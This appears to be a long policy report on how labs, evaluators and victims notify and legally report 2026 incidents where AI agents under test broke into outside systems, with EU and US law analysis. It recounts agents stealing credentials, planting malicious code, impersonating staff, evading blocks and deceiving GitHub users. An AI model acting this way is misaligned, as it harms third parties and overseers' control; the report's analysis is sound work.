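Software companies also have established channels for outsiders to report flaws, often for a reward. Anthropic runs similar schemes for security vulnerabilities and for weaknesses in its classifiers, and has an email address for safety problems. A tester can use such a channel without a contract, but it works best for flaws that the company can reproduce. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, told the 2024 workshop that AI systems are probabilistic, which makes harmful effects hard to pin down. If someone had reported Claude Mythos 5's behaviour in AISI's July test and Anthropic had repeated the test once, it would most likely have seen nothing wrong, because the model went out of scope in only about one run in five.

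Reporting to a single company is also the wrong way to handle a fault in an environment that several labs use, since the sender may not know which other labs use it. According to Anthropic, the Frontier Model Forum announced plans this year to share information beyond its members. That could let evaluators warn all the labs at once through one channel, if their contracts allow it.

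## Telling the organisations and people affected

When a model enters an outside company's server during an evaluation, that company has signed no contract with the lab or the evaluator and usually doesn't know a test is taking place. Someone has to identify the company, reach a person there who can act, and explain what the model did.

### Working out whom to tell

Investigators first search the transcripts and network logs for every outside address, website and account that the model used or contacted, then look for the owners. Finding the owner was probably simple in the Opus 4.7 case, because the model had attacked a company's own website. It is harder when an address belongs to a rented cloud server, since public records may name only the hosting company. The host knows its customer, though, and can at least pass on a message.

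A reasonable threshold for warning a person or organisation is whether the model got into their systems, took or changed something, left something behind, or tried to deceive someone. Anthropic's research model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into one, but servers on the open internet receive scans like that all day, so the owners of targets it only scanned don't need a warning.

The malicious Python package clearly meets that threshold, since it ran on 15 systems. One was a security company's scanner. Claude Mythos 5 stole credentials from it and used them to get further into the company's infrastructure. That company was one of the three that Anthropic tried to contact on 27 July. Anthropic also sent PyPI the technical traces of the attack, but in its July account it doesn't mention contacting the owners of the other 14 systems. Those owners should have been told, if anybody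 could identify them, because a stranger's code had run on their machines.

Sometimes only a platform can reach the people affected. In AISI's July test, its agents interacted with people through GitHub accounts, and GitHub is better placed than a tester to contact the person behind a username. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left on the site and to notify those people. It also contacted other affected parties.

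A single breach can also affect several organisations in different ways. Willison (2026), in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*, describes how the Hugging Face attack involved two other companies' products. OpenAI's agents got out through a flaw in Artifactory, made by JFrog, and then ran their attack from a server at the cloud company Modal, where a customer had left an access point open to anyone. Those affected had different needs, so one standard letter would have been little use to any of them. JFrog needed a description of the flaw so that it could write a fix, and it credited OpenAI staff in its release notes with finding eight vulnerabilities. Hugging Face needed to know what the agents had taken, and Modal's customer needed to close the access point.

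Many websites list a security contact in a public file called security.txt, but small businesses often don't have one. A message claiming that an AI has broken into a company's database looks a lot like a scam, so the sender should phone as well as write, and give a number that the recipient can check on the lab's website.

By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations affected by its incidents, and neither had noticed anything. It was still trying to reach the third and did not explain the difficulty. When the usual contact addresses don't work, a lab can ask the hosting company or the national cyber agency to pass on the warning.

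### What a useful notice contains

The recipient will want to know whether the intruder is still inside, what it took, and what to do tonight. A useful notice therefore gives:

- the times of the first and last activity, with the time zone, and whether the run has ended;
- the network addresses, accounts and email addresses that the model used, so that staff can search their logs and block them;
- how the model got in, since anyone else could use the same route;
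- which data and passwords it read, copied or changed, and who now holds the copies;
- anything it left behind, such as accounts, files or code;
- a named person who can answer questions and send extracts from the logs.

The sender should also say what they don't yet know. A first message with only the times and addresses is worth sending, because the recipient can use them to start searching.

In the Opus 4.7 case, the model took application and infrastructure credentials and reached several hundred rows of live data over four runs. The company would need to replace the credentials first, because anyone with the transcripts might be able to use them. It would then need to know which rows the model had seen, to work out whose data they contained. The lab's transcripts may contain copies of the stolen data, but they are also the best evidence of the break-in, so the lab should restrict access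 to them and consult the company before deleting anything.

A public announcement can't replace a private notice. It should usually leave out victims' names, since a named victim may still have the weakness that let the model in, but then a website owner can't tell whether it refers to their site. In October, Anthropic described its agents' activity on several websites without naming the sites. As Willison notes, The New York Times learned from two sources that the agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's site.

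### Who knew first

In several cases the victim or a bystander noticed the break-in first, unlike in Anthropic's cases, where victims seem to have learned of it from the lab.

| Case | Who noticed first | When the other side learned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three July cases | Anthropic, by 24 July | Anthropic tried all three organisations on 27 July and had reached two by 30 July |
| AISI's test | Probably a GitHub user | AISI's alarm went off on 28 July |
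| Epoch AI | Epoch AI, on 20 October | Trajectory Labs found the activity in its transcripts and told Epoch the next morning |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI's own test) | Hugging Face, by 16 July | OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI training run) | OpenAI, in August | OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September |

In the AISI case, someone warned publicly on GitHub that the agent's code was malware, and the agent was still running and replied. AISI shut down every run within an hour of its alert, so the warning probably came before the alert. Whoever wrote the warning had no way of knowing that the code came from a British government test.

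Hugging Face had the same difficulty on a larger scale. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said it did not know which model had powered the attack. It had tried to analyse its logs with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines instead. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, and it announced this the next day. If OpenAI had known earlier, it could have sent Hugging Face the agents' records, and Hugging Face would have had less to reconstruct. OpenAI ran this test itself, but the victim of an outside evaluator's test would be in the same position.

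The Medicare case had the longest delay of the five. It arose in training, not in an externally run evaluation. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened public and non-public files on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI learned of this in August. It told Services Australia, the responsible agency, on 10 September, according to Australian officials cited by Mint. That was 84 days after the access and 10 to 40 days after OpenAI found out.

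A provisional message from OpenAI would have let Services Australia check its own logs, and a national government is easy to contact. OpenAI may have wanted to establish first what the agent had opened, and the matter was less urgent because, according to officials, the portal held no individual medical records. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack lists incident response as one of four areas for improvement. OpenAI said it was still separately reviewing how it responds to incidents that arise in training.

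Several website owners found traces of OpenAI's agents on their own. SiliconANGLE reports that a moderator of a wiki called DSEWiki found the agents' messages to one another in June and began deleting them, and that the agents responded by making backup pages. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its systems after reports about other sites and found unauthorised edits, which seem to have begun in May, and failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool. These cases apparently came from training too, but they show that website owners who spot a strange agent have nobody to contact.

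A lab could partly close this gap by labelling its agents' web traffic with a contact address, as search engines' crawlers commonly do. An agent that hides its origin would lose the label, as the AISI agent would have when it switched to Tor. The label would still help in the ordinary case, where an agent acts as if it were in a simulation and doesn't hide its origin.

### Epoch AI's three events

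Epoch AI's case shows in unusual detail how an incident looks to the organisation affected. On 20 October, about 40 agents began searching its website for administrator passwords and the private logs of FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark. Trajectory Labs had asked them to find the official answers to FrontierMath problems that didn't exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up.

Epoch noticed the traffic and set up its message line for the agents. According to TecnoAndroid, Epoch received 487 messages over three hours, some signed with the names of real Epoch employees, and 36,411 requests to a decoy access point, about 200 a minute. A later investigation found more than 200 attempts to open the FrontierMath logs.

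Trajectory Labs discovered all this when it reread the agents' transcripts, and told Epoch the next morning. This was the fastest of the victim notices with known dates. Epoch still relied on Trajectory Labs for basic facts and has not independently verified which model the agents used. The larger failure was not getting Epoch's permission before the test. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that Trajectory Labs admits it should have done so.

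The two organisations agreed to continue the experiment on a local copy of the site. On 23 October, some agents reached the real site again. When one address was blocked, an agent switched to another, and when a filter stopped direct connections, an agent fetched the site's public pages through an outside reading service. From 26 October, Epoch AI took part in more experiments knowing that the agents would have internet access, and its live systems received more than 65,000 further requests. Epoch says that nobody accessed private data in any of the three events. Trajectory Labs suspended all its tests on 2 November, according to Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?*, 13 days after the first event.

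The quick notice on 21 October didn't prevent the next event, because the two organisations redesigned the test rather than stopping it. Epoch studies AI models, so it could make an informed choice to continue. A small shop that had just learned that 40 AI agents were attacking its website couldn't make that choice, and a tester shouldn't ask it to take part in the next round.

Epoch's agreement also changes how to count the events, because the agents were intruders on 20 October, but by 26 October Epoch had accepted that the agents might reach the internet. It is doubtful that this covered impersonating its staff. A tester that plans to use a real organisation's website should get written permission that lists what the agents may do, and give the organisation a phone number to call if it wants the test stopped.

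### The victim's own deadlines

A lab's notice can start a legal deadline for the company that receives it. If personal data is involved, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and British law both give the company 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to report it. The company must also tell the people whose data it holds if the risk to them is high.

Under guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, an organisation counts as "aware" once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. After a tip-off, the organisation may investigate briefly before the reporting period starts, but if the tip-off includes clear evidence, the period starts at once.

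Suppose a model under test copied 300 customer records from a Dutch retailer, and the lab writes to the retailer at 10:00 on Monday 7 September.

| | Detailed notice | Vague notice |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 10:00 | The lab sends log extracts that show the copied records | The lab writes that a model "may have accessed" the site |
| The retailer becomes aware | Monday, 10:00 | Wednesday, 15:00, when the lab sends the extracts |
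| The report is due | Thursday, 10:00 | Saturday, 15:00 |

The vague notice extends the retailer's deadline by more than two days, but its staff spend those days searching without knowing what to look for, and its customers wait longer for a warning. The retailer can't ignore the notice, because the regulators expect it to investigate promptly.

The regulator will ask roughly how many people and records the breach affected, what the consequences might be, and what the retailer has done about it. The retailer can supply this information in stages, but it will have to get some of it from the lab. For example, if the lab can show that the records were in a locked transcript that two employees had read, the retailer has a better case that the risk to customers is low.

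In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the EU reporting deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for breaches likely to cause a high risk.

Data-protection law covers only personal data, so it probably would not have applied to the Medicare statistics or to Epoch's benchmark logs. General cybersecurity law can cover some incidents that involve no personal data. The EU's NIS2 directive, for example, requires many organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident.

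The United States has no general federal breach law for private companies. The nearest equivalent is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which requires covered companies to report a serious incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred. This requirement will apply only once a final rule is in force. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and later moved its target for finishing it to May 2026.

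The Act excludes incidents that someone causes in good faith at the request of the system's owner, such as an ordinary security test. None of the companies in Irregular's cases had asked for a test, so the exclusion wouldn't cover those incidents.

Other American deadlines already apply. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Every state also has a data breach law, and since January 2026 California has generally given businesses 30 days to tell affected residents.

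### Who should send the notice

All these deadlines apply to the victim. The GDPR also requires a company that handles data on another's behalf to report breaches to it without undue delay, but this doesn't apply to a lab whose model breaks in from outside, because the lab isn't working for the victim. A lab that keeps copied personal records in its transcripts may have its own duties because it now holds that data, though the GDPR probably wasn't written with this situation in mind.

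The organisation that found the activity in its transcripts has usually been the one to tell those affected. Anthropic contacted the three companies itself, although the faulty environment was Irregular's, and said it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. AISI and Trajectory Labs also contacted those affected themselves when they were testing other companies' models.

A good general rule would be for whoever holds the transcript to tell the victim, because they can answer the victim's questions. The lab may have kept no record of an outside evaluator's test, and the operator of the test environment may know that a connection was open but not what any model did with it.

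The rule is less clear when two organisations hold the records. Irregular found that models from several clients had targeted the same real website. Its owner could have received a separate message from each lab, or none if every lab assumed that Irregular had sent one. The contract should therefore name one organisation to notify the owner and require the others to check within a day that the message has arrived. If it hasn't, they should send their own, even if the lab, the evaluator and the operator have not yet agreed who was at fault.

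## What European Union law requires labs to report

A lab that has told the victim about an incident may still have to report it to a regulator. In the European Union, the AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents". A break-in during an evaluation counts only if it caused certain kinds of harm, and for most of the 2026 cases, lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether it did.

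### Who must report, and to whom

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks, and the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The European Commission can also designate other models as posing systemic risk. Labs rarely publish exact figures for training computation, but the models in Irregular's tests were almost certainly above the threshold. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), an American company that puts its model on the EU market has the same obligations as a European one.

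The provider must track and document serious incidents, and report relevant information about them and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". It reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and "as appropriate" to national authorities. The Act doesn't specify a number of days, but "without undue delay" normally allows time for necessary checks and doesn't allow an organisation to delay for its own convenience.

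Article 55 also makes the reports confidential. A lab could therefore report on time without the public ever hearing of the incident.

### Harm that has already happened

The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the legal definition. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
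- an infringement of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights; or
- serious harm to property or the environment.

All four are outcomes, so an event that could have led to one of them but didn't is not a serious incident. AISI's agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a maintainer rejected it. That attempt alone would not have required a report. An open internet connection that no model used would not require one either.

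Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) distinguishes incidents, where harm has occurred, from hazards, where it might. The draft concerns a different duty, for makers of "high-risk" AI systems such as software that screens job applicants, and it expressly does not cover Article 55. The law firm Latham & Watkins suggests that companies subject to both duties can still use it as a reference point. The guidance could help them because many terms in the Act's definition of a serious incident are undefined or vague, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025). For example, the Act doesn't specify how much damage makes harm to property "serious".

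### The Code's reporting schedule

The deadlines in days come from the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Outside experts drafted the code to help labs comply with the Act.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
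| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

Each deadline runs from when the lab becomes aware that its model was involved. It applies even if the lab only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that the model caused the harm. The Code allows late reports only in "exceptional circumstances", which it doesn't define.

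The first report covers the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, and the lab's response. The lab notes anything it doesn't yet know, and the root-cause analysis can come later. The lab must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. An incident is resolved once the lab has taken corrective measures, so it can stay open long after the model has stopped. The lab has some control over when it takes those measures, but delaying them means writing more updates.

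The first report must also include any action the lab recommends that the authorities take. In July, when Anthropic suspected that other labs had the same problem with Irregular's environments, it could have recommended that the AI Office warn them. The Code doesn't oblige the Office to send such a warning, though, and confidentiality might limit what it could pass on.

A lab may combine similar incidents in one report if they occur within the first incident's reporting period. It is unclear whether that covers old incidents that a lab discovers together, like Anthropic's three in July. The rule covers only a lab's own incidents, so Anthropic's report could not have replaced Google's.

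The Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The law firm act legal remarks in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that one would expect a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

Near misses reach the Office more slowly, through updates to a lab's "Model Report". A signatory gives the Office this report before releasing a model, to explain why it considers the risks acceptable. If a near miss involving that model or a similar one seriously undermines the explanation, the lab must update the report within "a reasonable amount of time" and share the new version within five business days of approving it. The behaviour of Mythos 5 in AISI's test might well have called for an update, even if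 it caused no serious incident.

### Signatories and everyone else

The Code is voluntary. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. Meta declined to sign, according to PPC Land. So three of the four labs in Irregular's cases had committed to the schedule.

A signatory can cite the Code as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, that it complies with Article 55. If it misses a deadline, it breaks a commitment and loses its easiest way to show compliance, but it doesn't automatically break the law. Meta has the same legal duty to report without undue delay, and must show the Commission that it has another adequate way of meeting it. It would probably struggle to defend waiting a month when its competitors have promised to report cyberattacks within five days.

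### Would a break-in at a company's database count?

Claude Opus 4.7's break-in during a test by Irregular exposed a real company's credentials, several hundred rows of its data and its users' email addresses. The incident is a good example for seeing how these rules apply.

Nobody died, and there is no sign that the company runs critical infrastructure. Serious harm to property is also doubtful, since Anthropic hasn't reported that the model destroyed any data. Replacing stolen passwords costs money, but probably not enough to count as serious harm.

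The best argument for a duty to report rests on fundamental rights. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data, and the GDPR imposes obligations to protect it. Under the Act, every kind of harm has to be "serious" except death and an infringement of such obligations, so on a literal reading even a small infringement would count.

But somebody has to have infringed an obligation. It could be the company, if its security was too weak for the data it held, the lab, if it collected people's data without a legal basis, or neither. If the company and its users are all outside Europe, EU data protection law may not apply to the company. Anthropic has not named the company, so outsiders can't check whether the law applies.

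Using stolen credentials to read a company's database is a cyberattack in the ordinary sense, so it seems to fall under the Code's five-day category. However, the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cyberattacks, and under the Code, the Act's definitions take precedence where the two conflict. On a narrow reading, the Code only sets deadlines for events that already meet the Act's definition, so a cyberattack that caused none of the four harms wouldn't need to be reported.

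On a broader reading, the drafters meant serious cyberattacks to count in their own right. The drafters included a model copying its own weights out of secure storage, which might harm no outsider. The Code also asks signatories to interpret it in light of its purpose, which is to reduce systemic risk, and it lists large-scale cyberattacks among the main risks.

The narrow reading is probably the better interpretation of the law, since a voluntary code can't widen a statute, but the broad reading better matches what the signatories promised. A careful lab would report anyway, because a report takes little effort and, under the Code, isn't an admission of wrongdoing. The law firm act legal isn't sure that this protection will hold in practice. Even on the broad reading, a lab has to report a breach only if it is "serious", and it could argue that a breach of a few hundred rows isn't.

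The choice of category affects the deadline:

| | As a cyberattack | As a fundamental-rights infringement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic becomes aware | 24 July | 24 July |
| First report due | 29 July | 8 August |
| First update due, if still unresolved and the first report came on its due date | 26 August | 5 September |

Anthropic announced the incident on 30 July. A report filed within the five-day deadline would have reached the AI Office at least a day before that. No lab, including Anthropic, is known to have said whether it reported the Irregular cases to the Office.

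### A model that isn't on the market yet

Whether Article 55 covers a model still in pre-release testing is disputed. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, therefore concludes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. Lending a model to an Israeli firm for testing would be unlikely to count as placing it on that market.

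Parts of the Act also support the opposite view, that labs must report serious incidents that happen before a model's release. *Recital 115*, one of the Act's explanatory passages, applies the duty to report when the "development or use" of a model causes a serious incident, and much of a model's development happens before release. The Commission's guidelines treat the main training run as the start of a model's lifecycle, and the Code applies incident reporting to the entire lifecycle. A lab may have to notify the Commission of a new model before it has finished training it.

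The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a lab that relies on the IAPP's reading takes a risk.

The dispute matters less once the lab has released the model, because the Commission regards it as the same model before and after release. If Opus 4.7 was on sale in Europe by 24 July, Anthropic was already its provider when it learned of the break-in. That would make the case for a duty to report much stronger, even if the test took place before the release.

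Anthropic's internal research model, which broke into another company, is harder to bring under the law because Anthropic never intended to release it. The Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, so Article 55 may never apply to a model that stays inside the lab. But according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, internal use can count as placing a model on the market if it is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. An experimental model that only takes tests wouldn't obviously qualify, but if it broke into a database of European customers, the Commission could try to argue that it had affected their rights.

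This is a real gap, since an experimental model can do as much damage to a stranger's server as a released one.

### When only the evaluator knows

Read literally, the Code's deadlines don't start until the lab knows about the incident, even if the evaluator already does. In the Irregular case, OpenAI's five-day deadline would have started with the warning on 29 July, however long Irregular had known. OpenAI first heard about AISI's incident on 3 August, so if that incident had been reportable, OpenAI would have had until 8 August, 11 days after AISI's alarm.

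The Code's deadline seems to start when the lab itself learns of an incident, whether the outside evaluator is a paid supplier like Irregular or a government body like AISI. The Code refers to the signatory's own awareness, and data protection regulators similarly treat a company as aware of a breach at a contractor once the contractor has told it. One could argue that a lab should be treated as knowing what a firm it hires to test its model knows, since it could otherwise postpone its deadline by using a contractor that is slow to tell it about incidents. This argument has some force for Irregular, but much less for AISI, which the lab doesn't control.

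Anthropic held the transcripts of its own cases for months before anyone read them, and a company can hardly be "aware" of something that none of its staff has noticed. But Article 55 also requires labs to keep track of serious incidents, and a lab that never looks at its records may be breaching that duty before any reporting deadline begins. The AI Office could use this argument against a lab that claims it didn't know.

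The Code makes it harder for a lab to check outside tests for incidents. Signatories promise not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of independent evaluators' test runs without express permission, so the lab depends on the evaluator to report a break-in, as it does under zero data retention. An evaluator could solve this by giving permission in advance for searches for incidents only.

### What evaluators owe, and what labs do with outside reports

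Article 55 of the EU AI Act places no duty on evaluators, so Irregular could have kept the incidents to itself without breaching that article, though its contracts may have required it to report them. Article 73 contains a separate reporting duty, but it falls on providers of high-risk systems, and a hacking test does not normally count as a high-risk system.

The Code's standard for a qualified independent evaluator includes expertise, information security and a promise to protect confidential information, but no promise to tell the lab when a test goes wrong. Irregular might not even count as independent under the Code if it depends financially on the labs that hire it.

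The Code does ask labs to make it easier for others to report incidents. A signatory must tell users, companies that build on its model, and other third parties about any direct channels for reporting serious incidents to the lab or the authorities. It must also look for incidents in sources such as police reports, the press, social media and incident databases. If Epoch AI had written to Google about agents impersonating its staff, Google would have had to consider whether its model was involved and whether the harm was reportable.

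The Code doesn't require a lab to pass such information on to other labs or to the evaluator. When a third party reveals a fault in a shared test environment, the Code requires the lab only to report its own serious incidents to the authorities, so other labs that use the environment may not learn of the fault.

Signatories to the Code promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who test released models and publish what they find, and normally can't block publication for more than 30 business days. Evaluators lose this protection if, for example, they intentionally use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public, but an accidental break-in wouldn't meet that description. The promise is part of the Code's rules on monitoring models after release, so evaluators testing unreleased models can't count on it.

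### How the AI Office has used its powers

The reporting duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not formally enforce it for the first year. The Commission promised that, during that year, it would treat signatories that hadn't yet implemented everything in the Code as acting in good faith. Anthropic found its three incidents nine days before the year ended. If OpenAI had a five-day deadline in the Irregular case, it would have expired on 3 August, the day after the Office gained its enforcement powers.

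According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Office can now demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a lab to fix problems. In serious cases it can ask for a model's withdrawal from the market. The firm puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

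As of late 2026, the Office is not publicly known to have used any of these powers over an evaluation incident. It prefers to raise questions with a lab in "technical compliance dialogues" before turning to formal measures. These dialogues could be going on in private, so the lack of public action doesn't prove that the Office has ignored the summer's cases. The Commission has acted publicly on AI under other laws. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation into X under the Digital Services Act over sexualised images made with its Grok tool, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports.

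It makes sense for the Office to start with a conversation, because the meaning of "serious incident" is unsettled and a court might overturn a fine based on the broad reading of the Code. But the Office could publish its own reading of the rules without accusing anyone, including whether unauthorised access to a company's systems counts as a serious incident and whether the duty to report covers models being tested before release. Until it does, each lab has to decide these questions for itself, and a lab that would rather not report has a respectable legal argument.

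## What United States law requires labs to report

In the United States, the duty to report AI incidents comes from state laws, which set a much higher bar than the European rules. Probably none of the outside evaluations that went wrong in 2026 met it. California, New York and Illinois each require labs to report a "critical safety incident". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that the three laws define that term identically, so any gap in California's definition also exists in the other two. Only California's law was in force in the summer of 2026.

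### California's SB 53

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", which the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as anyone who has trained or started to train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. This threshold is ten times the one at which EU law presumes systemic risk.

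SB 53 requires labs to report incidents involving any frontier model, whether or not it has been deployed. Lending a model to an evaluator doesn't count as deploying it, so the lab doesn't have to publish a transparency report first. EU law may not cover Anthropic's internal research model, but SB 53 would if the model's training compute passed the threshold for a frontier model.

The lab must report the incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of "discovering" it. If the lab discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

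The report can be very short. It gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the lab was using the model internally. The lab may amend the report later but doesn't have to. Arnold and Llerena list what a government would still want to know after reading one, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what the prompts asked for, and how quickly the lab warned the people affected.

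The public can't obtain these reports through records requests. Cal OES and the attorney general may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. CalMatters (2025) notes that those copies may be redacted. SB 53 doesn't mention passing them to other labs or to victims. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an anonymized yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed.

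Under SB 53, a "large" developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Even the maximum is very little money for Google or OpenAI. A smaller lab that trains a frontier model has the same duty to report, but the law sets no penalty if it doesn't.

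Large developers must also publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. A developer that breaks its own framework violates the statute. A lab could therefore bind itself to report more than the statute otherwise requires, such as every break-in at an outside company, but the risk of a violation gives cautious labs a reason to keep their promises vague.

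### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates the final version to 27 March 2026 and describes the 72-hour reporting deadline as a marked departure from California's 15 days. Labs will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That office can make rules, so it could clarify the definition's vaguer words without waiting for the legislature. SB 53 gives Cal OES no general power to make rules.

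New York's report has the same four items as California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The penalties are higher, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* reports. The attorney general enforces the law. It gives private parties no right to sue, according to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, so a company that a model broke into would have to rely on other laws.

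Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026, and the law's main duties begin on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Labs will report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the 72-hour reporting period starts when the lab learns facts that support a "reasonable belief" that an incident occurred.

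| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Recipient | Cal OES | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| The clock starts when | The lab discovers the incident | The lab discovers the incident | The lab has grounds for a reasonable belief |
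| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |

The starting point for New York comes from Government Technology's coverage of the governor's first signing in December 2025. The 24-hour rule comes from a copy of Wikipedia's article hosted on Kris Yotam's wiki.

Illinois has the best starting point of the three for the reporting deadline. A California lab could say it hasn't "discovered" a critical safety incident until it has worked out whether its model was being deceptive, which might take months. Under a reasonable-belief rule, the lab has to report while still investigating.

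Illinois is also the first state to require independent audits of large labs. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor examines the company's internal controls and whether it substantially complies with the law. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the lab must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state. An auditor might well find an incident that the lab should have reported, but long after the 72-hour reporting deadline.

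### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 lists four kinds of event:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm;
- the lab loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

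A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Property includes intangible property, so destroyed data could count, but a fall in a company's share price doesn't.

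Under these thresholds, a lab that lost control of a model during testing would have to report the incident if the model broke one person's arm. It would not have to report if the model instead wiped a bank's records and caused $900 million in damage, as long as nobody was hurt and the model hadn't deceived the lab.

Only the deception category covers events that have harmed nobody, and it has an exception for deception that occurs in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The exception does not extend to other categories or other kinds of evaluation, although Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, describes SB 53's reporting rules as covering incidents that happen outside an evaluation. The exception makes sense for deception because labs build tests designed to get a model to switch off its monitor, and they would otherwise have to consider filing a report each time it did.

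A model that lied to its developer during a hacking test would probably fall outside the exception. Arnold and Llerena take the same view of the evaluation OpenAI was running when its agents attacked Hugging Face. In the statute, "this behavior" means deceiving the developer to get around its controls. A test of whether a model can exploit software isn't designed to elicit that, although a lab could argue that a capture-the-flag exercise invites the model to use any trick available.

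Arnold and Llerena's main complaint is that the definition is circular. A lab often can't tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether the episode reveals a greater risk of catastrophe, until somebody has investigated. The report was supposed to prompt that investigation, but the law makes those conclusions a condition for filing it.

### AISI's test and the PyPI package

In AISI's July test, a Claude Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. AISI ran the test in Britain, but SB 53 covers any critical safety incident "pertaining to" a developer's frontier models, with no mention of where it happens. If the incident qualified, Anthropic would therefore have had to report it after discovering it.

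The incident was almost certainly not reportable under SB 53. Nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply, and that requires deception "against the frontier developer", which here means Anthropic. The agent deceived strangers on GitHub by inventing a second reviewer. It also edited its earlier public posts to look harmless and considered taking a new identity after somebody challenged it, according to Lowenstein Sandler's summary of AISI's report. Nothing in the public record suggests that it tried to deceive Anthropic.

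The definition fits outside evaluations especially badly. Most of the controls around the model belong to the evaluator, so a model could trick its way past all of them without subverting the controls "of its frontier developer". A prosecutor might argue that an evaluator's controls count as the lab's when the lab hired the evaluator. That argument could work for Irregular, but it is very unlikely to work for AISI, which is part of a foreign government.

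Different facts could have made AISI's incident reportable:

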